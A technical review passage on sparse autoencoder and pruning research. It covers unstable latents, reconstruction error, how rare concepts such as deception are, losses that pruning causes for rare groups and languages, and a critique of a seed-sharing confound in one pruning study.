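The cause is the enormous activation values that dominate the variance in these models. Take an activation of (100, 0, 0), where the first number is the dominant direction. One latent pointing along (1, 0, 0) with a value of 100 can reconstruct it. Two latents pointing along (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), each with a value of 100, can also reconstruct it because their second components cancel. Another run might learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87) instead. TopK doesn't favor any of these solutions if it has active latents to spare. But a latent from the first pair and one from the second have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, so they would not count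 as a match.

Removing either latent from a pair leaves a squared error of about 10,000. Removing both leaves the same error, because nothing is left to cancel. Each latent's reconstruction contribution is therefore as large as the whole pair's, so adding the two scores would count the same signal twice. The scores depend on how the dictionary happened to divide one direction, and they provide little information about what the model represents.

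Ablation damage has the same problem. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested. Most of the damage came from disrupting the cancellation, and very little from losing the dominant signal.

These latents made up only about 1% of the alive latents in each model, but in the worst-affected models they filled most of the top 50. A rule that kept the highest-scoring latents would keep them ahead of useful latents for both common subjects, such as contract law, and rare ones, such as forgery. They also use up capacity on tokens with massive activations, where SAEs for three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents for the dominant direction.

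The problem has clear limits:

- It affects mainly the top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, more important latents were slightly more likely to reappear.
- The two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, did not show it.
- ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty avoided it in every model. In the example, the penalty would be 100 for the single latent and 200 for either pair, so training favours the single latent.

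Existing dictionaries can also be repaired by excluding latents that are partly aligned with the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan did this, between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 latents had a match in another run.

Rare latents are often unstable for a different reason. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which most latents that failed to reappear from one training run to the next fired rarely and had weak individual effects. They mostly responded to surface details of the text. Together, though, they covered much the same directions in each run. A rare latent that is missing from a second run is therefore not necessarily noise, and the information it carried may persist.

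### What the reconstruction error contains

If a model represents a rare feature but the dictionary has no latent for it, the feature's contribution should end up in the reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated how much of this error might consist of missing features. Working mainly with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, they tried to predict each token's error from its original activation with a linear map.

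Testing whether a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation can help identify missing concepts. In the forged-contract example, an SAE without a forgery latent leaves the forgery direction in its error, scaled by how strongly forgery is present, and a linear map may be able to recover that strength from the activation. Errors that the SAE introduces, for instance by activating the wrong latents, should be harder to predict linearly.

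The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. This is consistent with larger dictionaries learning some of the features that smaller ones leave in the predictable part.

Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs separately on the predictable part of one SAE's error and on the rest. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the other, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, so the split does not cleanly separate missing features from errors made by the original SAE.

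Even the predictable part of the error needn't consist of rare features, since some of it could come from features that are active on almost every token. A latent for such a feature would incur the sparsity penalty constantly, so training may leave the feature in the error. Engels and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, which is a little surprising if the error comes mainly from rare concepts that larger dictionaries learn one by one.

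There is better evidence that the reconstruction error contains learnable features from specialist subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text. These dictionaries had smaller and less linearly predictable errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries, which suggests that Gemma Scope had left out medical features that an SAE could learn.

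In some models, most of the raw error comes from a few tokens with massive activations rather than from missing concepts. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that such tokens, fewer than one in a thousand, accounted for essentially all the squared error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B. Engels and colleagues probably avoided much of this problem by skipping the first 200 tokens of each text.

The total error also can't show how many rare features are missing, because their combined share of the variance depends heavily on how quickly frequency falls with rank. Suppose a model has 1.2 billion features of equal strength and perpendicular directions, and a dictionary covers only the 12 million most common, so 99% are missing. Under Zipf's law, the missing features would account for about a fifth of the total variance. With α at 0.5, they would account for about 0.02%.

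### How rare safety concepts are

Templeton and colleagues measured frequency for elements, cities, animals and foods, but not for safety concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the safety latents they reported are successes chosen for reporting, so we can't use them to estimate what share of safety concepts the dictionary covers.

The threshold gives a rough idea of which concepts a sparse autoencoder is likely to contain. Broad subjects such as lying, crime and bioweapons should come up far more often than once in 90 novels' worth of text, but a particular step in making a pathogen might not. Weng and colleagues call safety a low-frequency domain, but two of their four topics, politics and violence, are common in newspapers.

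Checking this by counting takes a lot of text. In another July 2024 note, researchers at Anthropic had a language model search 160,000 short passages, about 20 million tokens, for examples of four concepts. They found too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to test its latent. A concept at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary would be expected to occur fewer than two times in that much text. Behaviours such as deception are even harder to count because they have no single name to search for.

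A concept's frequency also depends on the kind of text. Chatbot refusals are common in chat transcripts but rare on ordinary web pages. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the questions, its accuracy fell to 48%, and suppressing a single refusal latent raised it to 93%. An SAE trained only on web text might have had too few examples of refusals to learn that latent.

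The hardest case is deception by the model itself. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them. If the model uses the same feature for its own lies as for lies told by characters in novels, a dictionary could easily include a latent for it. If it uses a separate feature, that feature would be far rarer and could fall well below the threshold. A latent for deception in general might then not activate when the model lies.

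## What pruned networks lose: rare classes, groups and facts

Researchers can more easily find out what pruning removes from a network than what an SAE leaves out, because they know which classes and groups a labelled dataset contains and how common each one is. They can prune a network and count the new errors in each class or group. Since 2019, they have repeatedly found losses that don't show up in average accuracy. Some affect rare groups, and others affect examples that the network was already unsure about, which are not necessarily rare.

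### Images that pruned networks classify differently

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared groups of image classifiers so that the luck of a single training run would not affect the result. They used ImageNet, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, sorted into blond and not blond). For each dataset they trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 networks at each of four pruning levels, removing 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the weights during training, starting with those smallest in magnitude.

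For each test image, they found the most common prediction among the 30 unpruned networks and among the 30 pruned ones. If the two differed, they called the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or PIE. Neither prediction has to be right, so researchers can find PIEs without knowing the correct labels. Hooker and colleagues also tested each class for a significant change in its accuracy relative to the overall accuracy. On ImageNet, they found:

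| Compression | Accuracy | Classes with a significant change (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

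Some classes gained relative to the average and others lost, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, where pruning 90% of the weights significantly changed performance on two of the ten classes and made 2% of the images PIEs. Hooker and colleagues suspect that those networks still had enough weights for an easier task.

The smallest numbers in the table may be mostly noise. At the 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a significant change by chance, which is close to the 58 for 16-bit rounding and the 68 for 30% pruning. Rounding to 16 bits hardly changed the accuracy but still produced 2,019 PIEs, so about 2,000 of the images probably have votes so close that almost anything can change the outcome. If so, removing 90% of the weights added about 3,000 PIEs, or 6% of the images. The damage also affected more classes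 than the paper's phrase "a small subset" suggests, since it reached 637 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Images with close votes are more likely to count as PIEs, because a small shift can change the most common label. If 16 of 30 unpruned networks call a photograph a rock crab and 14 call it a fiddler crab, the photograph is a PIE when the pruned networks split 14 to 16. But a photograph that all 30 unpruned networks correctly call a rock crab isn't a PIE if 16 pruned networks still do, even though the other 14 now get it wrong.

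PIEs are hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of a sample of ImageNet PIEs correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images. Several objects appeared in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the others, and 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. Cartoons, paintings and sculptures made up 6% of the PIEs and 3% of the others.

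ImageNet has roughly the same number of training images for most classes, so these results provide little evidence about rare classes. They show that pruning changes predictions on ambiguous, mislabelled and atypical images. Only the atypical images resemble a rare feature, and a changed prediction on a mislabelled image doesn't necessarily mean the network has lost anything.

### Blond men and blond women

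Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) returned to CelebA in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* and broke down the errors by sex and age. The dataset labels people as male or not male. Blond men appear in 0.85% of the training photographs and blond women in 14%.

Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false positive rate, the share of non-blond people that the networks classified as blond, rose by 49.5% of its starting value for men and 6.3% for women. It rose by 36% for people not labelled young and 3% for those labelled young. Hooker and colleagues linked the difference between men and women to the scarcity of blond men and concluded that compression "cannibalizes performance on low-frequency attributes".

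But a false positive is an error about someone who isn't blond, and non-blond men are common in the data. When a network fails to recognise a blond man, the error is a false negative. In relative terms, false negatives rose much less for men than for women:

| Error | Unpruned | 95% of weights removed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond men called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | +49.5% |
| Non-blond women called blond | 4.12% | 4.38% | +6.3% |
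| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | +8.4% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% | +40.3% |

The unpruned networks already missed nearly two-thirds of the blond men, so their accuracy on that group had less room to fall. Pruning removed about 14% of the correct identifications of blond men and 10% of those of blond women. By that measure the rare group did lose more, but most of its disadvantage existed before pruning.

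The same paper has better evidence that rarity matters. Hooker and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition of a PIE with a score that adds up the changes in the vote counts. The first crab photograph would score 4 and the second 28. Attributes that were rare in the training data were overrepresented among the images with the highest scores. This holds across many attributes, though rare attributes may also be harder to recognise.

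### Why some groups lose more

Tran and colleagues, whose argument about cancelling slopes came up earlier, also derived a limit on how much pruning can harm a group. Let d be the length of the vector of changes that pruning makes to the weights. Then, for group a,

increase in loss ≤ ‖gₐ‖ · d + ½ · λₐ · d² + terms of order d³

Here gₐ is the slope of the group's average loss before pruning, and λₐ is the largest curvature of that loss in any direction. The same change to the weights can give two groups very different limits.

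With only two groups, the cancellation described earlier gives the smaller group the steeper slope. With three or more, the smallest group may not have the steepest slope. For example, if groups with 50%, 40% and 10% of the data have slopes of 4, −5 and 0 along a weight, the slopes cancel when weighted by size, but the smallest group's slope is zero.

The group's slope also depends on the network's errors. For a single example, the slope is the difference between the prediction and the correct answer, multiplied by how strongly the prediction responds to the weights. Groups that the network predicts poorly therefore tend to have steeper slopes.

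Curvature depends on how close the examples are to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one answer to another. If a two-class network assigns probability f to one class for an example, one part of the limit on curvature is proportional to f(1 − f). This factor is 0.25 when f is 0.5 and about 0.01 when f is 0.99, so that part is about 25 times larger for an example on the boundary than for one classified with 99% confidence, other things equal. This fits the human study of PIEs, since ambiguous photographs should lie near a boundary however common their class is.

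The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss. Tran and colleagues tested what happens in practice by pruning networks that classified faces by ethnicity. As they removed more weights, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, labelled White (42% of the data), but fell sharply for the smallest, labelled Others (7%), which also had larger slopes. However, the groups were also the classes the networks had to predict, so a pruned network that guessed the most common class whenever it was unsure would produce the same pattern.

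Their remedy is to retrain with an extra penalty whenever a group's loss differs from the overall loss. They applied it before pruning, after pruning or both. On large networks it narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups with little effect on overall accuracy. It worked less well on a small network that predicted ethnicity, with people grouped by age. With 90% of the weights removed, retraining after pruning reduced the gap from 13.4 to 5.0 percentage points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. The worst-off group can therefore have gained at most 4.7 points, and the best-off group must have lost at least 3.7. With 70% removed, accuracy fell by 3.2 points and the gap grew slightly.

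The penalty, like reweighting the data, requires a group label for every training example, so it can't protect a concept nobody has thought to label.

### How much pruning it takes

Later work found little harm from moderate pruning. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained networks to predict all 40 CelebA attributes at once and removed between 80% and 99.5% of the weights. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% to 91.5% with 98% of the weights removed. To measure bias, they compared how strongly an attribute is associated with a group in the network's predictions and in the true labels. If women make up 80% of the people with wavy hair but 85% of those the network predicts have it, the bias amplification is 0.05. Bias amplification hardly changed up to 90% pruning, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more clearly above 95%.

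Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better accuracy to a longer training schedule and to ranking weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. They trained for 100 passes through the data, compared with about 16 in the 2020 study of blond hair. But they also used a different measure of bias and trained on many attributes together. The joint training made a large difference by itself, as an unpruned network trained on a single attribute was about as biased as a 99.5% pruned network trained on all 40.

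Much of the harm they found came from the networks' threshold between yes and no. Unpruned networks predicted the less common value of an attribute 90% as often as it occurred, while networks pruned by 99.5% predicted it 81% as often. Adjusting each attribute's threshold so that predictions matched the true frequency almost eliminated the bias amplification at up to 90% pruning. The pruned networks had kept most of the relevant information but predicted the less common value too rarely.

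Pruning can harm some classes more than others even when none is rare. Good, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, studied datasets in which every class is equally common. They trained 30 networks per setting, removed between 50% and 98% of the weights, and retrained. Heavy pruning made classes with below-average accuracy fall further behind, especially on harder tasks and in smaller networks. Light pruning narrowed the gaps between classes and improved accuracy.

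Class frequency still seems to matter when researchers control for the other factors. In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) fitted a regression to the accuracy of nearly a million classes across 120,906 pruned image classifiers. She found that under-represented classes and classes with more complex images had lower accuracy after pruning, even after controlling for the share of weights removed, the pruning method, the dataset and each class's accuracy before pruning.

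Paganini also shows that comparing groups can miss the people who lose the most accuracy. She pruned a digit-recognition network to about 800 parameters, which reduced its accuracy from about 97% to 78%. Three groups of writers had similar average losses, but accuracy for one writer fell from 100% to 48%. Losses tended to be larger for writers whose digits were more tilted, a pattern that could not have been found from the group labels.

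### Facts and languages in pruned language models

Pruned language models lose facts before they lose the ability to use information in the prompt. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models with up to 33 billion parameters and measured what share of the weights they could remove before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The share was 30% for trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory, 50% when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and 70% when the passage contradicted what the models had learned in training and the task was to follow the passage.

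This fits the idea that pruning removes infrequently used information first, because any one fact is useful on very few tokens, while copying an answer from a passage is useful much more often. However, Jin and colleagues averaged over all facts, so their results don't show whether rare facts are lost before common ones.

A wrong answer from a pruned model doesn't prove that the fact is gone. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B using Wanda, which scores weights by their size and the strength of their inputs. They then asked the pruned model questions in nine languages. When it had to write the answer itself, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

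Of the questions that the unpruned model could answer both in writing and as multiple choice, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from a list for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, just too low to be chosen. Across languages, pruning cut the share of questions answered correctly from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one correct answer among ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

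Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. The recovery was much weaker in some other languages. When the pruned model failed in Swahili, ten random attempts found the answer 59% of the time, compared with only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Wen and colleagues suggest that more of the knowledge may really be lost in those two languages.

### The text used to calculate the scores

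Most methods for pruning language models score a model's parts on a small sample of text, called calibration data, which is usually in English. In *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested how much the language of this sample matters in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has dozens or hundreds of small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Experts are more like latents than single weights are, because each expert is a separate unit that is active on only some tokens.

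They removed whole experts with a method called REAP, whose score is

saliency of an expert = average of (routing weight × size of the expert's output), over the tokens sent to it

The routing weight is how much the model relies on that expert for the token. Because the average covers only the tokens that reach the expert, a rarely used expert can score as high as a common one. This is close to the earlier per-firing ranking, which put the rare unit B ahead of the common unit A. But an expert that receives no tokens from the sample scores zero and is pruned first.

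Rasymas and Kvedaras used about 2 million tokens of English text, Lithuanian text or a mixture to choose which experts to prune from four models. When they used English text and removed a quarter of the experts, reading comprehension accuracy fell by a median of 1.7 percentage points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the most extreme case, one model kept 93.3% accuracy in English but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, no better than guessing among four answers.

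Switching to Lithuanian text removed most of the damage. The remaining difference between the two languages averaged 3.0 points at this level of pruning, and English comprehension was no worse than with English text. The two samples had 90–94% of the kept experts in common, but the experts removed with English text had handled 20.2% of the routing for Lithuanian and 13.6% for English. In the last layers, Lithuanian relied on eight experts for 55–72% of its routing, compared with 19–39% for English, so losing one of them could do a lot of harm.

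Averaging importance per firing protects a rare function only if the sample includes text that uses it. An expert that matters greatly for Lithuanian may still receive a few English tokens on which it plays a minor role. Rasymas and Kvedaras suggest that this makes the expert look unimportant.

Calibrating on English text doesn't always hurt other languages. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that, for seven languages, English text worked about as well as text in the language itself under moderate pruning, and fell behind only when few experts remained. Those languages have far more text online than Lithuanian does. Calibrating on a mix of languages can also do harm. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a balanced sample helped Hindi and Marathi but made Tamil much worse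 when the researchers removed two blocks of layers from a Llama model.

These studies measured comprehension, translation, question answering and prediction, so they don't show whether pruning weakens safety behaviour such as refusals more than it weakens other abilities.

### The score, the capacity or the retraining

Pruning might hurt a rare group more because the saliency score undervalues the parts of the network that the group depends on. The greater loss might also occur because a smaller network has less capacity, whichever parts remain, or because the network wasn't retrained enough to recover.

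The Lithuanian experiment is the clearest evidence that the score matters. The model, scoring formula and number of experts removed stayed the same, and neither case involved retraining. Only the text used to compute the scores changed, and most of the loss in Lithuanian performance disappeared. At least in these models, removing a quarter of the experts left enough capacity for both languages.

The evidence from random pruning is more ambiguous. Good and colleagues found that, unlike magnitude and gradient pruning, it did not widen the gaps between classes at any pruning level. Classes that had done worse than average tended to do better than average afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that any loss of weights makes weak classes weaker. But it only shows that the new gaps didn't follow the old ranking, and they could still have been large.

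Random and score-based pruning are also hard to compare fairly, because removing weights at random does so much general damage. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tested how many training passages GPT-2 XL could still reproduce word for word after losing some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The model reproduced 473 passages when the researchers removed heads that a benchmark marked as redundant, and 330 when they removed heads at random. Random removal also raised perplexity from 10 to 147, so that model had lost much more than the passages. A fair test would compare networks with the same average accuracy.

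The best evidence that limited capacity causes these losses comes from small, unpruned networks. Jin and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found the same pattern as with pruning. Models more than 30% smaller recalled noticeably fewer facts, but could still use the prompt when 60–70% smaller. These models were fully trained and involved no saliency score, so neither a bad score nor a lack of retraining can explain the result. Capacity probably also contributed to the losses when Rasymas and Kvedaras removed half the experts. Even when they used Lithuanian text, three of the four models lost 6–15 points in Lithuanian, and the fourth fell to chance level. But they did not retrain these models, so some of that loss might have been repairable.

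The case for retraining rests mainly on Iofinova and colleagues, who found small effects of pruning with a longer schedule but changed too much else to isolate the schedule's effect. In the 2020 CelebA study, pruning ended at step 9,000 of 10,000, leaving 1,000 steps to recover. With 256 photographs per step, the network would have seen about 2,200 blond men in those steps, counting repeats. A group that made up 1 in 100,000 photographs would have appeared two or three times. Retraining on ordinary data therefore helps rare groups least, even if it would restore performance on them given enough examples.

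The three causes can act together, and their relative importance probably depends on how much of the network is removed. Under moderate pruning, the choice of score and data can determine whether the network is almost unharmed or fails completely in one language. Every method loses something when pruning is very heavy, and a better score can only change what is lost.

### From weights to latents

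A weight usually serves many features, while a latent ideally serves one, so the harm from deleting each spreads differently. Deleting a weight slightly changes the network's output on many inputs, and the network is most likely to reclassify the examples closest to a decision boundary. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, a small study of one class of photographs, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this sharing. After they removed 70% of the weights, accuracy was almost unchanged, but most of the visual concepts they extracted for "parachute" had become mixed with unrelated textures and text.

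If the rest of the dictionary stays fixed, deleting a latent changes the reconstruction only on tokens where that latent fires. In the forgery example, the reconstruction would stay the same on 99,999 of every 100,000 tokens. The part of the theory about examples near a decision boundary and the findings about ambiguous photographs therefore don't carry over to latents. The argument about averages still applies, and it applies more directly to latents than to weights that common features share.

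Better reconstruction after retraining is also weak evidence that a concept is still readable in a sparse autoencoder. A pruned classifier recovers if its remaining weights produce the right answer again, whichever weights those are, but a researcher reads a sparse autoencoder's individual latents. Suppose someone deletes the forgery latent, and after retraining the narrative prose latent, whose direction partly overlaps with it, rises from 2 to 2.32 on the forged contract. The squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.71, but the researcher sees only slightly more narrative prose and no sign of forgery.

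Deleting a latent does not harm the language model. The forgery direction is still in the model's activations, and only people using the dictionary are affected. Pruning the model's own weights, by contrast, can remove the ability itself, though the multilingual results suggest that pruning often just makes the answer harder to produce.

The lesson about calibration text applies almost unchanged to latents. A latent at the threshold of the largest Claude dictionary, which fires once in 12 million tokens, would have about an 84% chance of never firing in the 2 million tokens used in the Lithuanian study. Lithuanian, at 0.17% of a recent large web crawl, is about 20,000 times more common than that, and blond men in CelebA are more common still. The pruning studies show harm to groups at those frequencies, so applying their results to much rarer concepts is extrapolation.

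The method behind PIEs could also help here, because it doesn't require anyone to name the missing concept. Researchers who filter a dictionary could run the full and filtered versions on the same text and rank the tokens by how much the reconstruction error increases on each one. If tokens from forged contracts ranked near the top, someone could notice the gap without looking for it. The text would have to contain some forged contracts, though, and averaging the increase over all tokens would hide the gap again.

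## Do rare features survive weight pruning better than common ones

The strongest evidence against a bias toward common features comes from Borobia and colleagues, who pruned three small language models and trained SAEs on each model before and after pruning. In nearly every comparison, latents that seldom fired were more likely to reappear after pruning than latents that fired often. If pruning does spare rare features, the worry about losing them may be partly misplaced. But the two SAEs in each comparison probably started from the same random weights, which alone could produce much of the pattern.

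### Matching latents before and after pruning

Borobia and colleagues removed between 20% and 60% of the weights from Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, either by magnitude or with Wanda, which also takes each weight's inputs into account. Without retraining the models, they then trained TopK autoencoders, with 64 latents active per token, on middle-layer activations from 1.5 million tokens of educational web pages. The dictionaries had eight latents for every dimension of the activations (9,216 latents for Gemma 3).

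A latent counts as surviving if the pruned model's dictionary contains a latent with a similar decoder direction. The cosine similarity must be at least 0.7, and in the main measure each latent must also be the other's nearest match. Borobia and colleagues sorted the unpruned model's latents into five equal groups by firing rate and calculated how many in each group survived:

| Model and weights removed | Perplexity before and after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
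|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 30% by magnitude | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3, 30% by Wanda | 64 → 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3, 50% by magnitude | 64 → over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 3, 50% by Wanda | 64 → 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2, 30% by magnitude | 410 → 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2, 30% by Wanda | 410 → 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 30% by Wanda | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
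| Llama 3.2, 50% by Wanda | 17.7 → 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 50% by magnitude | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent, which is a rank correlation of −1.0. In 15 of 17, the correlation was −0.8 or lower. The correlation measures only the order of the five groups, but the table shows that the gaps between them are usually large too. The gaps also don't depend on severe damage to the model, since Llama with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda still predicted text nearly as well as before.

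### Whether common features share more weights

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent latents carry generic information, such as common syntax, in weights that many features share, so pruning would easily disturb them. Rare latents would depend on more specific sets of weights, which pruning is less likely to disrupt all at once.

None of their experiments measured how much the weights overlap, and the argument isn't obviously right. Under superposition, rare features share weights too.

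The mildest condition is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. When Wanda removed 30% of Llama's weights, 43.5% of the most frequent latents lost their match, but perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. A model that had lost nearly half of its most-used features should predict text much worse. It seems more likely that most of the features are still there and the new dictionary divides them up differently. Borobia and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that frequent features may be destroyed "in the geometric sense" but not in the functional one.

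The badly damaged models raise the opposite problem, because it is hard to believe that as much specialised information survived in them as the survival rates suggest. After magnitude pruning removed half its weights, Gemma 3 had a perplexity of over a million, worse than guessing uniformly from its vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Yet 22.5% of its rarest latents counted as survivors. In Llama, 77.2% did, at a perplexity of 2,583. The middle layer may have been damaged less than the output, but both models could barely predict text.

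### A shared starting point

Borobia and colleagues also trained several dictionaries on the same model from different random starting weights (seeds). Only 1.1–3.9% of latents matched between seeds, compared with 50–80% between an unpruned model and a lightly pruned one. They take this gap as confirmation that the survival rates reflect pruning and not the variability of SAE training.

But the gap is strange, because two dictionaries trained on the unpruned model learn from the same activations and should match at least as well as a dictionary from each model. The pairs that matched well must have had something else in common, and the obvious candidate is the seed. Borobia and colleagues write that they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between conditions, which fits this explanation, although they don't state outright that the pruned model's dictionary also started from seed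 0.

Before any training, two dictionaries with the same seed match perfectly. Two with different seeds hardly match at all, because random directions in Gemma 3's 1,152 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude. Training then moves the latents away from where they started. If two latents start together, each ends with a cosine similarity of c to the starting direction, and their movements are perpendicular to each other, then

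cosine similarity between the two latents = c²

For the latents to match at 0.7, c must be at least 0.84, so both can turn by 33 degrees in unrelated directions and still count as the same.

Rare latents would plausibly change direction less during training because they get fewer updates. A rare latent could therefore match simply because it stayed close to the shared starting point. A frequent latent would move further, and in the pruned model it would be trained on altered activations.

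This explanation is an inference, since Borobia and colleagues don't report how far their latents moved. The Adam optimizer, if they used it, would also weaken the link between firing rate and movement. A shared start alone can't explain why survival in Gemma 3 fell from 83.9% when Wanda removed 20% of weights to 17.3% when it removed 60%. If the latents had just stayed in place, survival would have been close to 100% throughout. Comparing levels of pruning may therefore be informative even if comparing rare and common latents is not.

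This problem has a precedent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, discuss earlier work that successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using the Gemma Scope dictionaries. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same seed, and they concluded that the positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

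### Dictionaries that stay near their random start

One might expect a dictionary that had barely moved from random weights to work badly, so that someone would have noticed. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with some of their weights frozen. In one version the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and in another the encoder did. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. For BatchTopK dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they found:

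| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy at detecting a concept with one latent | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model's output place Paris in Japan, for example, without altering other facts about Paris. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on a test of how well a language model could explain individual latents, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Full training helps, most clearly with reconstruction. But a dictionary can score well on the usual tests while its latents stay close to random directions, so decent scores don't rule out a shared-start effect.

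Ordinary training can also leave latents near their start for a long time. Korznikov and colleagues found that 5% of the way through training, after about 6,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0002, a JumpReLU dictionary already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions had hardly changed. In the pruning study, Borobia and colleagues trained their dictionaries for at most 20,000 steps, at a learning rate that began at 0.00005 and decayed. The sum of the learning rate over all steps roughly indicates how far Adam could move a weight. That sum is about 1.2 for Korznikov and colleagues at the 5% point, ignoring any warm-up, and 0.5 for the whole of Borobia and colleagues' training. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it makes it plausible that the latents in the pruning study moved little.

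The reconstruction figures are also compatible with the idea that Borobia and colleagues' latents stayed near random directions. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, their dictionary explained 59% of the variance, about as much as the one with a frozen random decoder. But the frozen-decoder dictionary had four times as many latents and 160 active per token instead of 64, so the similarity doesn't prove the idea.

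### How often latents reappear from another seed

A match rate of 2–4% between seeds is much lower than the rates in other studies. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a smaller one for Pythia-160M. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports rates from 54.5% for dictionaries of 32,768 latents to 91.8% for dictionaries of 512. Agreement between seeds depends on the autoencoder's design as well as its size. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

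The amount of training also affects how well dictionaries from different seeds agree. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries from three seeds on Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents had a match in both other dictionaries. Among latents that matched in both or in neither, the share matching in both rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion. Borobia and colleagues had only 1.5 million tokens, and their Gemma dictionaries would have gone through them between 27 and 55 times, depending on batch size. They attribute the poor agreement between seeds to the many equivalent ways of dividing up the activations, but dictionaries that had trained too little to move far from their different random starting points would also agree poorly.

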